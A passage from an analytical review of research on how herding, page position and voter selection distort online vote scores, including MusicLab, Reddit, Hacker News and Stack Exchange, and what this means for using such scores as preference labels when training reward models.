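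In the table, inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same number of downloads and approaches 1 as a single song takes nearly all of them. The next column gives the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. For the world without counts, the researchers made this comparison by randomly splitting the participants into two groups. The last column is calculated from the total listens and downloads that Salganik and colleagues published.

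| Experiment and condition | Order of songs | Inequality | Difference between worlds | Downloads per 100 listens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no counts | Random | 0.25 | 0.5 points | 29 |
| 1, counts | Random | 0.35 | 0.8 points | 30 |
| 2, no counts | Random | 0.20 | 0.4 points | 39 |
| 2, counts | By downloads | 0.51 | 1.3 points | 40 |

A song's share of downloads typically differed by 1.3 percentage points between two worlds, which is large given that the average share was 2.1%. The best songs, judged by their downloads in the world without counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. Songs in between could finish at almost any rank.

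Experiment 1 shows that counts can increase inequality without any ranking. The much larger increase in experiment 2 suggests that ranking adds to it, but the layout and the participants also changed, so the difference can't be confidently attributed to ranking alone. In the first experiment 36% of participants were female, compared with 74% in the second. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews other researchers' attempts to separate the effects of ranking and counts, and reports that Hogg and Lerman found position to have twice the effect of social influence. The review also mentions a MusicLab-style experiment that found no evidence of social influence.

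In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues argue that social influence doesn't have to make outcomes unpredictable. In their experiment, ranking affected unpredictability more than displayed counts did. When they ranked stories by quality instead of popularity, displayed counts helped good stories become hits.

In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) got results similar to the main MusicLab result from 2,930 participants with different demographics and tastes. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they displayed false counts that inverted the songs' true popularity. Some songs stayed popular because people believed they already were, although the best songs recovered over time. The false counts weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity,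 and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

### What people try and what they keep

Most MusicLab participants listened to only one of the 48 songs, and most downloaded none. A song therefore needed listeners before it could get downloads. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalyzed the data as two separate decisions, first whether to listen to a song and then whether to download it.

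In their model, the chance that the next listener chooses a particular song is proportional to:

position × (α × appeal + downloads so far)

Position is how likely people are to click on the song's place on the menu. Appeal is how often people chose the song when they saw only its title and the band's name. The constant α determines how quickly the displayed downloads come to outweigh appeal. After listening, a person downloads the song with a fixed probability, which Krumme and colleagues call its quality and which doesn't depend on the download count.

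With α at 900 for the grid and 200 for the ranked column, simulations of the model came close to the inequality and unpredictability in the real experiments. So displayed popularity can produce MusicLab's results by changing only which songs people try. Krumme and colleagues conclude that displayed popularity didn't change whether people downloaded a song after hearing it.

Their direct evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the fit of the model. They show that songs with appealing titles were no more likely to be downloaded after a listen, but those figures come from the world without counts, where counts couldn't have influenced anyone. The totals in the table are more relevant. With and without counts, people downloaded nearly the same proportion of the songs they heard, and the small differences could be due to chance. But counts could still have made people more likely to download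 popular songs and less likely to download unpopular ones, leaving the overall proportion unchanged. A better test would compare each song's downloads per listen in the worlds where it was popular with those in the worlds where it wasn't.

If Krumme and colleagues are right, dividing a song's downloads by its listens is a simple way to separate attention from preference in MusicLab. Suppose 30% of listeners download a song, and it gets 100 listeners in one world and 20 in another. It gets 30 downloads in the first world and 6 in the second, but its downloads per listen are the same. Dividing by listens would remove most of the effect of herding along with the effect of position.

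The same correction would probably work less well for votes. In MusicLab, people saw the counts on the menu and then heard the song on another page, whereas Reddit shows the score next to the comment while people read it. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* makes a similar point about images, which people see together with the signals around them. Muchnik and colleagues found that a planted vote changed the proportion of upvotes as well as the number of votes, so a comment's net score per view would still include some herding.

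Collecting more votes wouldn't solve this either. Krumme and colleagues simulated experiment 2 with 100,000 listens instead of 2,500. Without counts, the differences between worlds fell to about 1% of their earlier size, as we would expect when random error averages out. With counts and ranking, they fell only to 0.8 percentage points, because each world had settled into its own ranking.

### A note that halved the scores

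Researchers can also change the information around an item without changing its score. *Reddit's /r/worldnews community used a series of nudges to push users* (Nieman Lab, 2017) describes an experiment that J. Nathan Matias ran with the moderators of r/worldnews, a news subreddit with over 15 million subscribers. The moderators listed news sources, mostly British and Australian tabloids, that often drew complaints about sensational headlines and unreliable information. For two months, posts linking to these sources had either no note, a pinned comment encouraging readers to check the facts, or a pinned comment that also encouraged them to downvote claims they couldn't verify.

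The fact-checking note roughly doubled the number of comments with links. It also reduced the posts' scores to 49.1% of the control level on average, although the articles were the same. Matias had worried that the extra comments would instead make Reddit's ranking promote the posts.

The note that also encouraged downvoting had no significant effect on scores. Matias suggested that some readers disliked moderators telling them how to vote and did the opposite, but he had no data on individual votes. Without that data, nobody can say how the first note halved the scores either. Readers might have downvoted more or upvoted less. A few missing upvotes early on could also have lowered a post's ranking, so that fewer people saw it.

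### Choosing the true score

These experiments show that a displayed score can cause part of the later score, which is the effect Stanford's documentation warned about. The control group's scores should not be treated as the correct ones, because control comments also had displayed scores and were subject to herding too. If the first reader of a control comment upvoted it, later readers saw the same score they would have seen after a planted upvote. The experiment compares voting histories that differ by one vote.

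A developer also can't use the average effect to correct individual scores. Dividing every score by 1.25 would leave the order, and therefore every preference pair, unchanged. A useful correction would require knowing which comments had lucky early votes, and the average doesn't provide that.

MusicLab's world without download counts is a better candidate for measuring true preferences, and a natural benchmark for statistical corrections, because it removed both herding and fixed positions. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by download shares in that world. But those shares still depend on which titles made people curious. Suppose 200 people try song P because its title is intriguing, and 20% download it, while 80 people try song Q and 45% download it. P has more downloads, 40 to 36, but the people who heard Q liked it much more.

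Every participant's menu listed both songs, so P ranks higher if exposure means seeing the title, and Q ranks higher if it means hearing the song. More randomization would not settle which definition to use. An annotator who reads two complete answers is like someone who has heard both songs. Reddit voters may have stopped reading an answer after its first line, like the participants who never clicked on Q.

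In the r/worldnews experiment, the scores without a note show how readers ordinarily reacted to tabloid stories, and the scores with a note show how they reacted after a reminder that the stories might be false. A developer who wants a model to write what people click on and enjoy might prefer the scores without a note. A developer who wants answers that people would still approve of after checking them has reason to prefer the scores with a note, even though the moderators influenced them.

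## Observational studies of visibility and vote totals

An experiment can show that one early vote changes a comment's final score, but few researchers get permission to experiment on a live site. Most evidence about visibility comes from people who recorded ordinary votes as they arrived, then tried to estimate how many were due to an item's position on the page. This is difficult because good items also tend to get good positions.

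### How early votes lead to later ones

Votes improve an item's position, which brings it more votes. The strength of this feedback loop depends partly on the ranking formula. Stoddard gives the formulas that Reddit and Hacker News used in 2014. Within a subreddit, Reddit sorted posts with positive net scores by:

hot score = log₁₀(net score) − age in minutes / 750

A post needs ten times the net score to rank level with a post 750 minutes (12.5 hours) newer. Doubling the score makes up for just under four hours. Because of the logarithm, the first few votes matter far more than later ones. The nine upvotes that take a post from a net score of 1 to 10 help it as much as the 9,000 that take it from 1,000 to 10,000.

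Hacker News used:

top score = (upvotes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Some stories were penalized for certain features, such as being controversial, but the penalties usually made little difference. Age has a larger exponent than upvotes, so every story eventually falls in the ranking. A half-hour-old story with 3 upvotes has a ranking score of 0.33, so it ranks above a ten-hour-old story with 50 upvotes, which scores 0.26.

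To see how much a good starting position helps a story, Stoddard looked at Hacker News stories that entered the main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes, within 30 minutes of submission. The site shows 30 stories per page, and the page where each of these stories first appeared depended mainly on the votes and ages of the other stories at the time.

| Page where the story first appeared | Median final score | Mean final score |
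|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 57 |
| Second | 5 | 20 |
| Third | 4 | 4 |

After adjusting for the time and day of submission, Stoddard estimated that starting on the front page added 57 upvotes on average. The unadjusted gap between the first and third pages was slightly smaller, possibly because a story with 3 upvotes reaches the front page most easily during quiet hours, when fewer people are there to vote for it.

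The comparison isn't quite a random experiment, because stories that attract votes faster rank higher and may also be better. Under the ranking formula, a story that gets its 3 upvotes in five minutes has a peak ranking score about 40% higher than one that takes half an hour. Quality could explain some of the difference in final scores, but probably not most of a sevenfold difference in medians.

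*Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but much smaller effect from minor changes in position. The researchers recorded r/popular, a Reddit feed of currently active posts from many subreddits, every two minutes for about 11 months from March 2022. They compared posts that had just climbed the feed with posts that had been about equally likely to climb, judging by age, title, rank and earlier comments. Posts that rose at least one place then received comments about 8% faster, and posts that rose at least five places about 10% faster. The researchers measured comments, not votes, and the posts may have differed in ways they couldn't observe.

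Position also matters on sites where votes don't affect the ranking. In *Top Comment or Flop Comment?*, Risch and Krestel (2020) analyzed 61 million comments from the website of the British newspaper the *Guardian*. The site showed the oldest comments first, regardless of upvotes. Earlier comments received more upvotes on average, which Risch and Krestel attribute to more people seeing them.

Researchers have corrected for the effect of posting order by comparing each comment only with comments that held the same place in other discussions. For example, a third comment with 20% of the upvotes on the first ten comments did well if third comments usually get less than 20%. The method needs no view counts, but it assumes that early and late comments are equally good on average. If the people with the most to contribute post first, the correction removes a real difference in quality.

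### Estimating the equal-exposure score

Stoddard used ordinary voting records to estimate the scores articles would have received with equal exposure. Every ten minutes for twelve days in 2014, he recorded the position and votes of articles on Hacker News and in several large subreddits. Because articles moved up and down, he could compare the votes the same article received in different positions, and the votes different articles received in the same position.

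His model assumes that the number of votes an article gets in ten minutes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The expected number is:

expected votes = exp(article effect + position effect + a × age + s × log of displayed score)

The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials of its terms, so each term scales the number of votes up or down. The position effect represents how many people look at a given place on the page. The age term allows for news going stale and for regular visitors having already seen the article. The term for the displayed score is meant to capture herding. The remaining term, the article effect, represents how readily people vote on this article compared with others in the same circumstances.

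Suppose that in ten minutes article P gets 8 votes at position 10 and article Q gets 3 votes at position 40. If the model estimates that position 10 gets four times as many views as position 40, Q would have received 12 votes at position 10. Other terms aside, Q has the larger article effect even though it received fewer votes.

Stoddard estimated equal-exposure scores by keeping the article effect and dropping the other three. For Reddit, he then multiplied the result by the fraction of votes that were upvotes minus the fraction that were downvotes. That difference equals 2 × approval share − 1, so this is the formula from the first section with exposure held constant.

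He tested the method on data from the MusicLab experiment. He used the eight worlds that showed download counts to predict downloads in the world that didn't. The predictions were too low overall but very nearly proportional to the actual downloads, so they put the songs in almost the right order.

This shows that the method can work, but MusicLab was an easier case than Reddit. Each song had eight separate histories, so good luck in one world could offset bad luck in another. The experiment also assigned participants to worlds at random. A Reddit article has only one history, and its audience changes if it reaches the site's main front page. Stoddard tried to limit that effect by excluding observations from the top few positions in each subreddit.

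Nobody knows the true equal-exposure scores on Reddit or Hacker News, so he could test only how well the model predicted votes in data he had set aside. It accounted for half to two-thirds of the variation. In r/news and r/pics, however, the full model estimated that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50, and he had to drop the displayed-score term. Articles with high scores are nearly always in high positions, which makes it hard for any model of ordinary voting data to separate herding from position bias.

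The next table shows how closely the estimated equal-exposure scores matched both the actual scores and the number of views each article probably got, given the positions it had occupied. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Source of data | Rank correlation with actual score | Rank correlation with estimated views |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 | 0.49 |
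| r/todayilearned | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| r/videos | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| r/pics | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| r/news | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| MusicLab | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Stoddard found these correlations surprisingly high. Few mediocre articles became the most popular in their subreddit, and few very good ones ended up with low scores. Final scores matched his estimates better on Hacker News than on any subreddit. He had expected the worst match there because readers can't downvote a weak story off the front page, and weak stories did get relatively more views.

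The correlations look weaker when scores are used to label preference pairs. If the actual scores and the estimated equal-exposure scores have roughly a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.80 means that they put about 80% of random pairs in the same order. For a correlation of 0.54, they agree on about 69%. Labeling pairs by actual score would therefore contradict the estimated scores for about 20% to 31% of pairs.

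The true error rate could be higher or lower. Stoddard calculated both scores from the same votes, so a lucky burst of votes raises both and makes them agree more than they should. But some of the disagreement comes from errors in his estimates, not the actual scores.

A more serious limitation is that the method works only for articles that got some attention. Of the about 5,000 articles that appeared on Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. Articles in the final data had a median of 21 votes on Hacker News and 38 on Reddit. Stoddard concludes that popularity is a good guide to relative quality among articles like these, but thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that few people have seen the best item.

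Stoddard's results are reassuring for a site that wants a respectable front page, but less so for a developer comparing a popular answer with one that hardly anyone scrolled down to. He studied links to outside articles and excluded discussion forums, so his correlations may not apply to the comments that developers use to train reward models. Repeating the study on Reddit would be difficult because, after 2014, outsiders had to request each article's approval share individually instead of collecting 1,000 at once.

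### Popular images that failed the first time

Reposts provide some evidence about items that got no attention, since the same link gets more than one chance. In a 2013 study, Eric Gilbert found that users had ignored about 52% of popular r/pics links the first time someone posted them. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, points out that these can't simply have been bad links, since they later became popular. He also cautions that r/pics isn't representative of Reddit as a whole.

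Gilbert could count only images that eventually succeeded, so the rate at which users ignore good images could be higher than his figure of 52%. Suppose 100 equally good images each have a 30% chance of success each time they are posted, and people repost half of the failures once. Thirty images succeed immediately, and the 35 reposts produce about 10 more successes. Only about a quarter of the 40 popular images failed the first time, although 70 of the original 100 did. But a repost may also have a better title, in which case the first failure wasn't entirely bad luck.

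Stoddard extended this work to 61,110 YouTube videos submitted to r/videos in 2012. He counted a video as popular on Reddit if one of its posts reached the top 10% by score. Among popular videos with over a million views on YouTube, 59% had succeeded on their first submission, compared with 76% of those with fewer views. People had submitted the widely viewed videos an average of 3.6 times, compared with 1.5 for all videos, so these videos had more chances to succeed after a failed first submission.

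Reposting can help a good link overcome an unlucky start, but it does little for the comments in a preference dataset. If readers overlook an answer, other people have little reason to post it again in the same thread, so its score stays at 1 or 2.

### Correcting the direction of votes

Stoddard's model adjusts the number of votes an article gets but not its approval share. Muchnik's experiment with planted votes showed that herding affects approval shares too. Other researchers have therefore tried to correct the direction of individual votes, using the order in which people cast them.

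In *Beyond Exchangeability*, Lee, Jin and Mimno (2016) proposed a two-stage model called the Chinese Voting Process. A user first chooses a response to vote on, favoring those near the top of the page. The user then votes it up or down depending on its quality, its existing proportions of positive and negative votes, and its length compared with other responses.

The order of the votes matters in this model. Suppose one answer gets three upvotes followed by three downvotes, and another gets three downvotes followed by three upvotes. Both have a net score of 0. Lee and colleagues assume that it takes more conviction to disagree with a clear majority than to agree with it, so they give more weight to the fourth vote in each sequence. The second answer therefore gets a higher quality estimate.

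Votes might also change direction for other reasons. Someone may have posted a comment exposing an error in the first answer, or the second author may have fixed a mistake. In those cases the later votes do deserve more weight, but not because casting them took courage. If a link from another site brought in a hostile crowd, though, the model would give extra weight to people who don't normally read the forum.

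Lee and colleagues applied the model to Amazon product reviews and 82 forums on Stack Exchange. Comments on a response tended to be more positive when its estimated quality was higher, and this relationship was more consistent than the one between comments and display rank. However, the model uses position only to predict which response people will vote on, so it doesn't account for the possibility that being at the top makes people more likely to vote up.

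Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, added this to the equation for the vote itself:

probability that a vote is positive = σ(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

Here σ is the logistic function used in the Bradley-Terry model, and q is the answer's quality. R is the proportion of earlier votes that were positive, L is the answer's relative length, and D is its position, with 1 at the top. The method estimates λ and β for each community, ν for each question, and q for each answer.

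For example, let q be 0 and λ and β both be 1, and ignore length. If the answer is at the top of the page and 90% of its earlier votes are positive, the next vote has an 80% chance of being an upvote. If the same answer is in fourth place and its earlier votes are evenly split, the chance is 67%. Counterfactual Voting Adjustment uses the fitted equation to predict how people would vote on each answer over the same range of positions and voting histories, then ranks answers by those predictions.

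The adjustments can be small. Liu and colleagues constructed a case in which two answers each got three upvotes, one always in first place and the other always in second. The method gave the answers qualities of 0.466 and 0.486.

Interpreting the predictions as what would happen in a different position requires assuming that there are no hidden confounders. That is, apart from the answer's length, nothing missing from the data affects both the next vote and the answer's position or earlier votes. An author's reputation could easily violate this assumption, since a well-known expert may attract early upvotes and keep attracting them wherever the answer appears.

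An answer's quality is another difficulty, because it partly determines the votes the answer already has. Liu and colleagues acknowledge assuming that perceived quality affects only the next vote, not earlier ones. If that assumption is wrong, their method could count some of the effect of quality as herding and discount upvotes that an answer deserved.

Liu and colleagues tested the new method in two ways. In the first, they generated artificial votes that imitated the statistics of real forums, on answers whose true quality they had chosen. For the politics forum, the rank correlations imply that net scores put about 69% of pairs of answers in the right order, while the Chinese Voting Process and the new method each managed about 74%. But they generated the votes from their own equation, so this test shows only that the method works if the equation is correct.

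In the second, they used real votes from the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities. Since nobody knows the true quality of those answers, they had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rate how helpful each answer was and how positive its comments were. Their method agreed with the helpfulness ratings better than both net scores and the Chinese Voting Process did in 75% of communities, and with the comment ratings in 74%. On the politics forum, net scores agreed with GPT-4o's ratings on about 54% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, while their method agreed on 63%.

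GPT-4o is a weak standard of truth here. Liu and colleagues didn't compare its ratings of these answers with those of human readers, and they leave the gap between GPT-4o and human evaluation to future work. Its ratings of comment sentiment and answer helpfulness also aren't independent, because a single prompt asked it to rate the sentiment of four comments and then the answer's helpfulness "considering all the comments". In the example they publish, the answer recommends textbooks on a branch of mathematics, and two of the comments simply recommend other lecture notes, so their tone reveals little about the answer. If GPT-4o's ratings were reliable enough to serve as the truth, a developer could label preference pairs with them and wouldn't need votes.

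The method also leaves out people who read an answer and didn't vote, because Stack Exchange doesn't publish who read what. It adjusts the approval share among voters, not the vote rate. Stoddard's method captures differences in how readily people vote but leaves any herding in the approval share uncorrected. An estimate of the equal-exposure score would need to correct both the approval share and the vote rate.

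### Votes that depend on other items

These models all assume that each item has a fixed quality, and that position and earlier votes distort the score that is meant to measure it. But readers may judge an item by comparing it with the items around it, or with opinions they already hold. Amazon's reviews provide evidence of both. Customers can say whether a review was helpful, and the percentage of respondents who say yes is an approval share.

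*How Opinions are Received by Online Communities* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Kossinets and colleagues, 2009) studied about a million book reviews with at least ten helpfulness votes each. The further a review's star rating was from the book's average, the fewer voters found the review helpful. Reviews slightly above the average were rated more helpful than reviews equally far below it.

Reviews with more typical ratings may get more helpful votes because they are better written. To check this, the researchers looked for text that people had copied from one product's reviews to another's, and found 8,313 pairs. In one pair, nearly the same complaint about headaches appeared under *Sing 'n Learn Chinese* and *Sing 'n Learn Korean*. On one product 26 of 30 voters found it helpful, and on the other 7 of 11 did. The copy whose rating was closer to its product's average generally had the higher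 share of helpful votes. Writing quality therefore can't explain the whole pattern, although a copied review may describe one product more accurately than the other.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues show that a simple model can explain these results without assuming that readers want to conform. In the model, each reader votes for reviews whose opinion of the book is similar to their own. If 70 readers would give a book five stars and 30 would give it one star, and each finds a review helpful only when its rating is within one star of their own, five-star reviews get 70% approval and one-star reviews get 30%. A three-star review gets none, although its rating is closest to the average of 3.8. In the real data, reviews with average ratings were also voted less helpful than those on either side when a book divided opinion.

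The approval share in this example measures how many readers agree with the reviewer, which depends on who the readers are. Risch and Krestel saw something similar at the *Guardian*. Even after they corrected for position, political comments with many upvotes mentioned the Labour party more often, and the Conservatives less often, than those with few. In a survey after the 2017 election, 73% of the newspaper's online readers had voted Labour and 8% Conservative. Equal exposure wouldn't remove this effect, because readers could still judge each comment by its politics.

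Readers also consider an item's rank when they vote. Sipos, Ghosh and Joachims (2014), in *Was this review helpful to you?*, found that Amazon users vote more on misranked reviews, and that these votes tend to move the reviews towards their correct rank. For example, if a review deserves to be third but the site puts it first, some readers vote against it because it is above better reviews. The same readers might vote for it if it were tenth. This works against position bias and herding, which both help items that are already near the top.

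Corrective voting can protect a site from the worst effects of lucky early votes, but only for items that people still see. It also changes what a vote means, since people may downvote a review they like because it is ranked too high, or upvote one they find merely adequate because it is ranked too low. Once a review reaches the right place, people have less reason to vote on it, so its total partly depends on how long it was in the wrong place. Neither Stoddard's model nor Counterfactual Voting Adjustment can represent this properly, because in both, a given position has the same effect on good items as on bad ones.

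Corrective voters also don't grade each item on an independent scale, which Hillinger's reply to Arrow assumed voters could do. If a site deleted a weak review that was ranked too high, readers would have less reason to upvote the better review below it, and that review's score would change even though nobody's opinion of it had. Corrective votes resemble an annotator's choices in that the voter has compared at least two items, but only ones that happened to be near each other. These may not include the other response in the developer's preference pair.

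### Scores that are almost pure volume

On some sites the direction of votes hardly varies. Chan and colleagues found a median approval share of 93% on r/popular. By their figures, posts one standard deviation above and below the typical value have approval shares of about 98% and 86%. With the same number of votes, their net scores would differ by a factor of 1.3. Scores one standard deviation above and below the typical value differ by a factor of 6.7. Most of the variation in score therefore comes from how many people voted, although some of it arises because the researchers observed posts at different ages.

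Moltbook, a site much like Reddit, is a more extreme case. Its participants are AI agents, programs that use language models to post, comment and vote on their own. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected over four million posts from the site's launch in January 2026 until October. Only 0.31% of the 13.5 million votes on the posts they analyzed were downvotes, so the overall approval share was 99.7% and the total net score was 99.4% of the number of votes.

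To check whether the choice of vote measure mattered, De Marzo and colleagues compared how upvotes, net scores and total votes grew with the number of comments on a post. All three grew at practically the same rate. A post with ten times as many comments had about six times as many votes by any of the measures. Earlier research on Reddit had found that upvotes grow roughly in proportion to comments.

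The agents may have cast few downvotes because they ignored posts they disliked or because their instructions made them reluctant to criticize, so the scarcity of downvotes doesn't show that they liked nearly everything. The voters also may not have been independent, since security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents. Upvotes were more closely related to the author's karma than to the length of the discussion, which could mean that established authors write better posts or that more agents see their posts.

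Moltbook posts get almost no downvotes, so if a developer labeled preference pairs by net score, the label would almost always favor the post with more votes. Approval share wouldn't separate the two posts, because it would be near 100% for both, and a method that corrects the direction of votes would have almost no downvotes to learn from. The developer would need to know how many agents saw each post without voting on it.

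## Surveys and independent judgements of what votes mean

Voting records don't include people's reasons for voting or the people who read an item without voting. Researchers have to question people or watch them browse to learn about either. They can also show the items to new people without the scores and check whether their judgements match the votes.

### How it feels to receive votes

Cheng and colleagues wanted one number for how favorably a community had received a comment. They asked 66 paid workers to imagine getting votes on a comment of their own. Each question gave a number of upvotes and a number of downvotes, both from 0 to 20, and the workers rated how they would feel on a seven-point scale. They gave 4,302 ratings, with at least nine for each combination. The researchers then checked how well three measures predicted the average ratings:

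| Measure | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Approval share | 92% |
| Net score | 88% |
| Upvotes alone | 41% |

The workers responded mainly to the proportion of upvotes. Getting 16 upvotes and 4 downvotes felt about the same to them as getting 4 and 1, although the net scores are 12 and 3.

This is good evidence against counting upvotes alone, but weaker evidence for preferring approval share to net score. If every combination of upvotes and downvotes from 0 to 20 is equally common, the two measures share more than 80% of their variance, so any rating that follows one will nearly follow the other. They diverge more when totals are large, which the workers were not asked about. For example, a comment with 1,000 upvotes and 900 downvotes has a net score of +100 and an approval share of 53%.

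The survey also concerns people who receive votes rather than people who cast them. An author might be delighted by ten upvotes from readers who misunderstood the comment. Reddit displays only a comment's net score, so its author would have to look up the proportion of upvotes before it could affect how they feel.

### Judging items without seeing the votes

The same researchers' blind test, described earlier, more directly addresses what voters prefer. Across 171 comments, approval shares accounted for only 12% of the variance in hired workers' ratings, while the approval shares that a model predicted from the text accounted for 25%.

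The model used only pairs of adjacent words, but it was trained on half of a site's comments, which averaged out much of the random variation in individual votes. If 80% of a site's readers would approve of a comment and ten readers vote, the share of upvotes will typically differ from 80% by about 13 percentage points through chance alone.

The model predicted real votes poorly. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.22 with actual approval shares, so they explained about 5% of the variance. If votes and workers' ratings were related only through what the model could detect, their correlation would be about 0.11 (0.22 × 0.5), but it was about 0.35. Votes therefore seem to contain some information about quality that word pairs don't, such as whether an argument makes sense. Together, the votes and the predictions would account for roughly 31% of the variation in the workers' ratings.

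These calculations assume that the 0.22 also applies to the 171 comments. That sample is small, so a gap as large as the one between 12% and 25% would arise by chance about one time in 15 even if votes and predictions were equally good guides to the workers' ratings.

*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) collected independent judgments in a form much closer to a preference pair. Players of an online game saw two images posted to the same subreddit, with their original titles but no scores. They said which image they preferred and guessed which had scored higher on Reddit. The guessing was there to make the game fun. Players made 20,674 judgments on 400 image pairs, about 50 per pair.

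In 68% of pairs, most players preferred the image with the higher net score. When one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half, the figure was nearly 90%. Among high-scoring images, differences in score did little to predict which one players preferred. This supports Stanford's advice to prefer pairs with a wide score gap, at least for images, although few of the 400 pairs had very different scores.

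View counts, a rough measure of attention, predicted the majority's choice almost as well as votes did, even though Reddit users could also vote images down. The majority chose the image with more views on Imgur, which hosted many of the pictures, in 65% of pairs. The difference from the 68% for votes is within the margin of error. The same image led in both votes and views 86% of the time. Views aren't a pure measure of exposure, however, because upvotes bring in more viewers.

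Individual players agreed with the Reddit scores only 54% of the time, while majorities agreed 68% of the time. For both figures to hold, the typical majority must have been small, around 61%. A developer who labeled these pairs by net score would mark many images as "preferred" that a randomly chosen player was barely more likely to pick.

Some of the disagreement comes from the game rather than from Reddit. If the population splits 55 to 45, a group of 50 will favor the less popular image about a quarter of the time. Many players came from a subreddit about web games, and they judged the images months or years after people first voted on them. The researchers left out pairs in which both images had scored in the bottom half, because test players found them too hard. Still, 68% is just below the 69% to 80% agreement implied by Stoddard's estimates of equal-exposure scores, and it comes from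 people's choices rather than a model.

### Who votes

Most of Reddit's daily visitors aren't logged in, so they can't vote. PPC Land reported that Reddit averaged 130.3 million daily visitors in the second quarter of 2026, and 77.7 million of them (60%) were logged out. These may be the last such figures, since Webull's *Reddit (RDDT) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records that Reddit will stop reporting the split.

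Many people with accounts rarely vote. *Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) used a browser extension to log the clicks, page loads and votes of 309 recruited Reddit users for a year. For about half of them, votes made up less than 1% of recorded activity. In the questionnaire that followed the GuessTheKarma game, 63% of respondents said they voted on posts, but only 13% said they voted in the listing of new posts. The early votes that most affect a post's position may therefore come from a small minority of voters.

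The browser logs also show that participants had opened neither the content nor the comments of 73% of the 41,540 posts they voted on. Nearly a third of voters opened one or the other before voting less than 20% of the time, and 17% did so at least 80% of the time. Frequent voters were no more likely than others to skip the content.

A vote on an unopened article is mostly a vote on its headline. Such votes aren't always careless, because some posts are little more than a title and people may have read the article elsewhere. The 73% figure also doesn't apply to comments, which readers can usually see in full without clicking. The votes used to train reward models on Reddit comments may therefore be better informed than votes on posts, though a browser log can't show whether anyone read a long answer to the end.

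Silent users are hard to study because they leave no trace. To get around this, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, recruited 520 Americans before they became active or silent. They randomly assigned them to six private subreddits, posted 20 political issues for discussion over four weeks, and surveyed everyone each week. The participants wrote 5,819 comments in total, but 189 people wrote none.

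Participants who stayed silent were more likely to find the discussion toxic, polarized and disrespectful, but age, gender and education didn't predict silence. Yet among people who wrote at least one comment, those who saw the discussion as toxic and polarized wrote more, as did men, people with a strong interest in politics, and people who thought their own views were far from the group's. Paying participants $2 for each day they commented made participation somewhat more equal, while reminders to be civil had no detectable effect on it.

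Oswald and colleagues measured commenting, but voters may be a different group. Donati and Song ran Facebook ads about racial justice that reached about 135,000 people. Only around 1% commented, while reactions such as likes were far more common. Men were much more likely than women to comment, while women were more likely to respond without commenting, usually positively. Users in conservative areas commented more but reacted less. Adjusting votes for the known characteristics of commenters could therefore make the bias worse.

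*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) asked 58 members of political subreddits whether they would upvote other people's comments expressing views that they themselves held and thought acceptable to post. They said they probably would in 83% of cases when they thought most of the subreddit agreed with the view, but in only 65% when they thought most of it didn't. If a forum had 60 readers with the majority view and 40 with the minority view, those rates would produce 50 upvotes for the majority view and 26 for the minority view, so a ratio of 1.5 to 1 among readers would become 1.9 to 1 in upvotes.

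The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for other factors. It was clearer that people who agreed more strongly with a view were more likely to say they would upvote it, as the derivation based on the effort of voting assumes. But people who posted often were also more willing to upvote, however strongly they agreed, and that derivation requires ease of voting to be unrelated to such habits.

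### Why people vote

*What gets upvoted and downvoted on reddit?* (Priestley, 2014) surveyed 489 adults, recruited mainly from three subreddits. They voted on 15 comments, explained their votes, and rated the importance of various influences. The most important reason for upvoting was wanting other people to see the item. Participants also valued information, relevance, compliance with the subreddit's rules, empathy, humor and agreement with their own opinions. Rudeness was a common reason for downvoting. For example, 65% downvoted a comment that called Reddit's users smug and self-righteous.

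Readers may upvote something they don't like, such as a grim news story or a warning about a faulty product, because they want others to see it. They may also enjoy a joke without thinking it belongs at the top of the page. Participants also gave inconsistent answers about agreement and disagreement. Priestley suggests that this may be because many users frown on downvoting an opinion just because they disagree with it, which could make people reluctant to admit to it. A few sites have responded by adding a separate vote for agreement.

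Official instructions only partly settle what a vote means. The instructions for Stack Internal, a version of Stack Overflow for companies, are to upvote posts that show research effort and are useful and clear. Readers must still decide whether to upvote a useful answer that is badly written. Stack Overflow also awards badges for voting. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* reports a small survey in which eight of 62 Stack Overflow voters (12.9%) said that badges were one of their motives.

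Some people know the rules and ignore them. On r/unpopularopinion, members are supposed to upvote opinions that are unpopular, even if they disagree. In interviews for *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), some members said they voted by agreement anyway. Suppose 100 people vote on an opinion that 90 of them reject. If everyone follows the rule, its score is +100. If everyone votes by agreement, it is −80. If half of each camp follows the rule and half votes by agreement, it is +10, which is almost no guide to what the voters think of the opinion.

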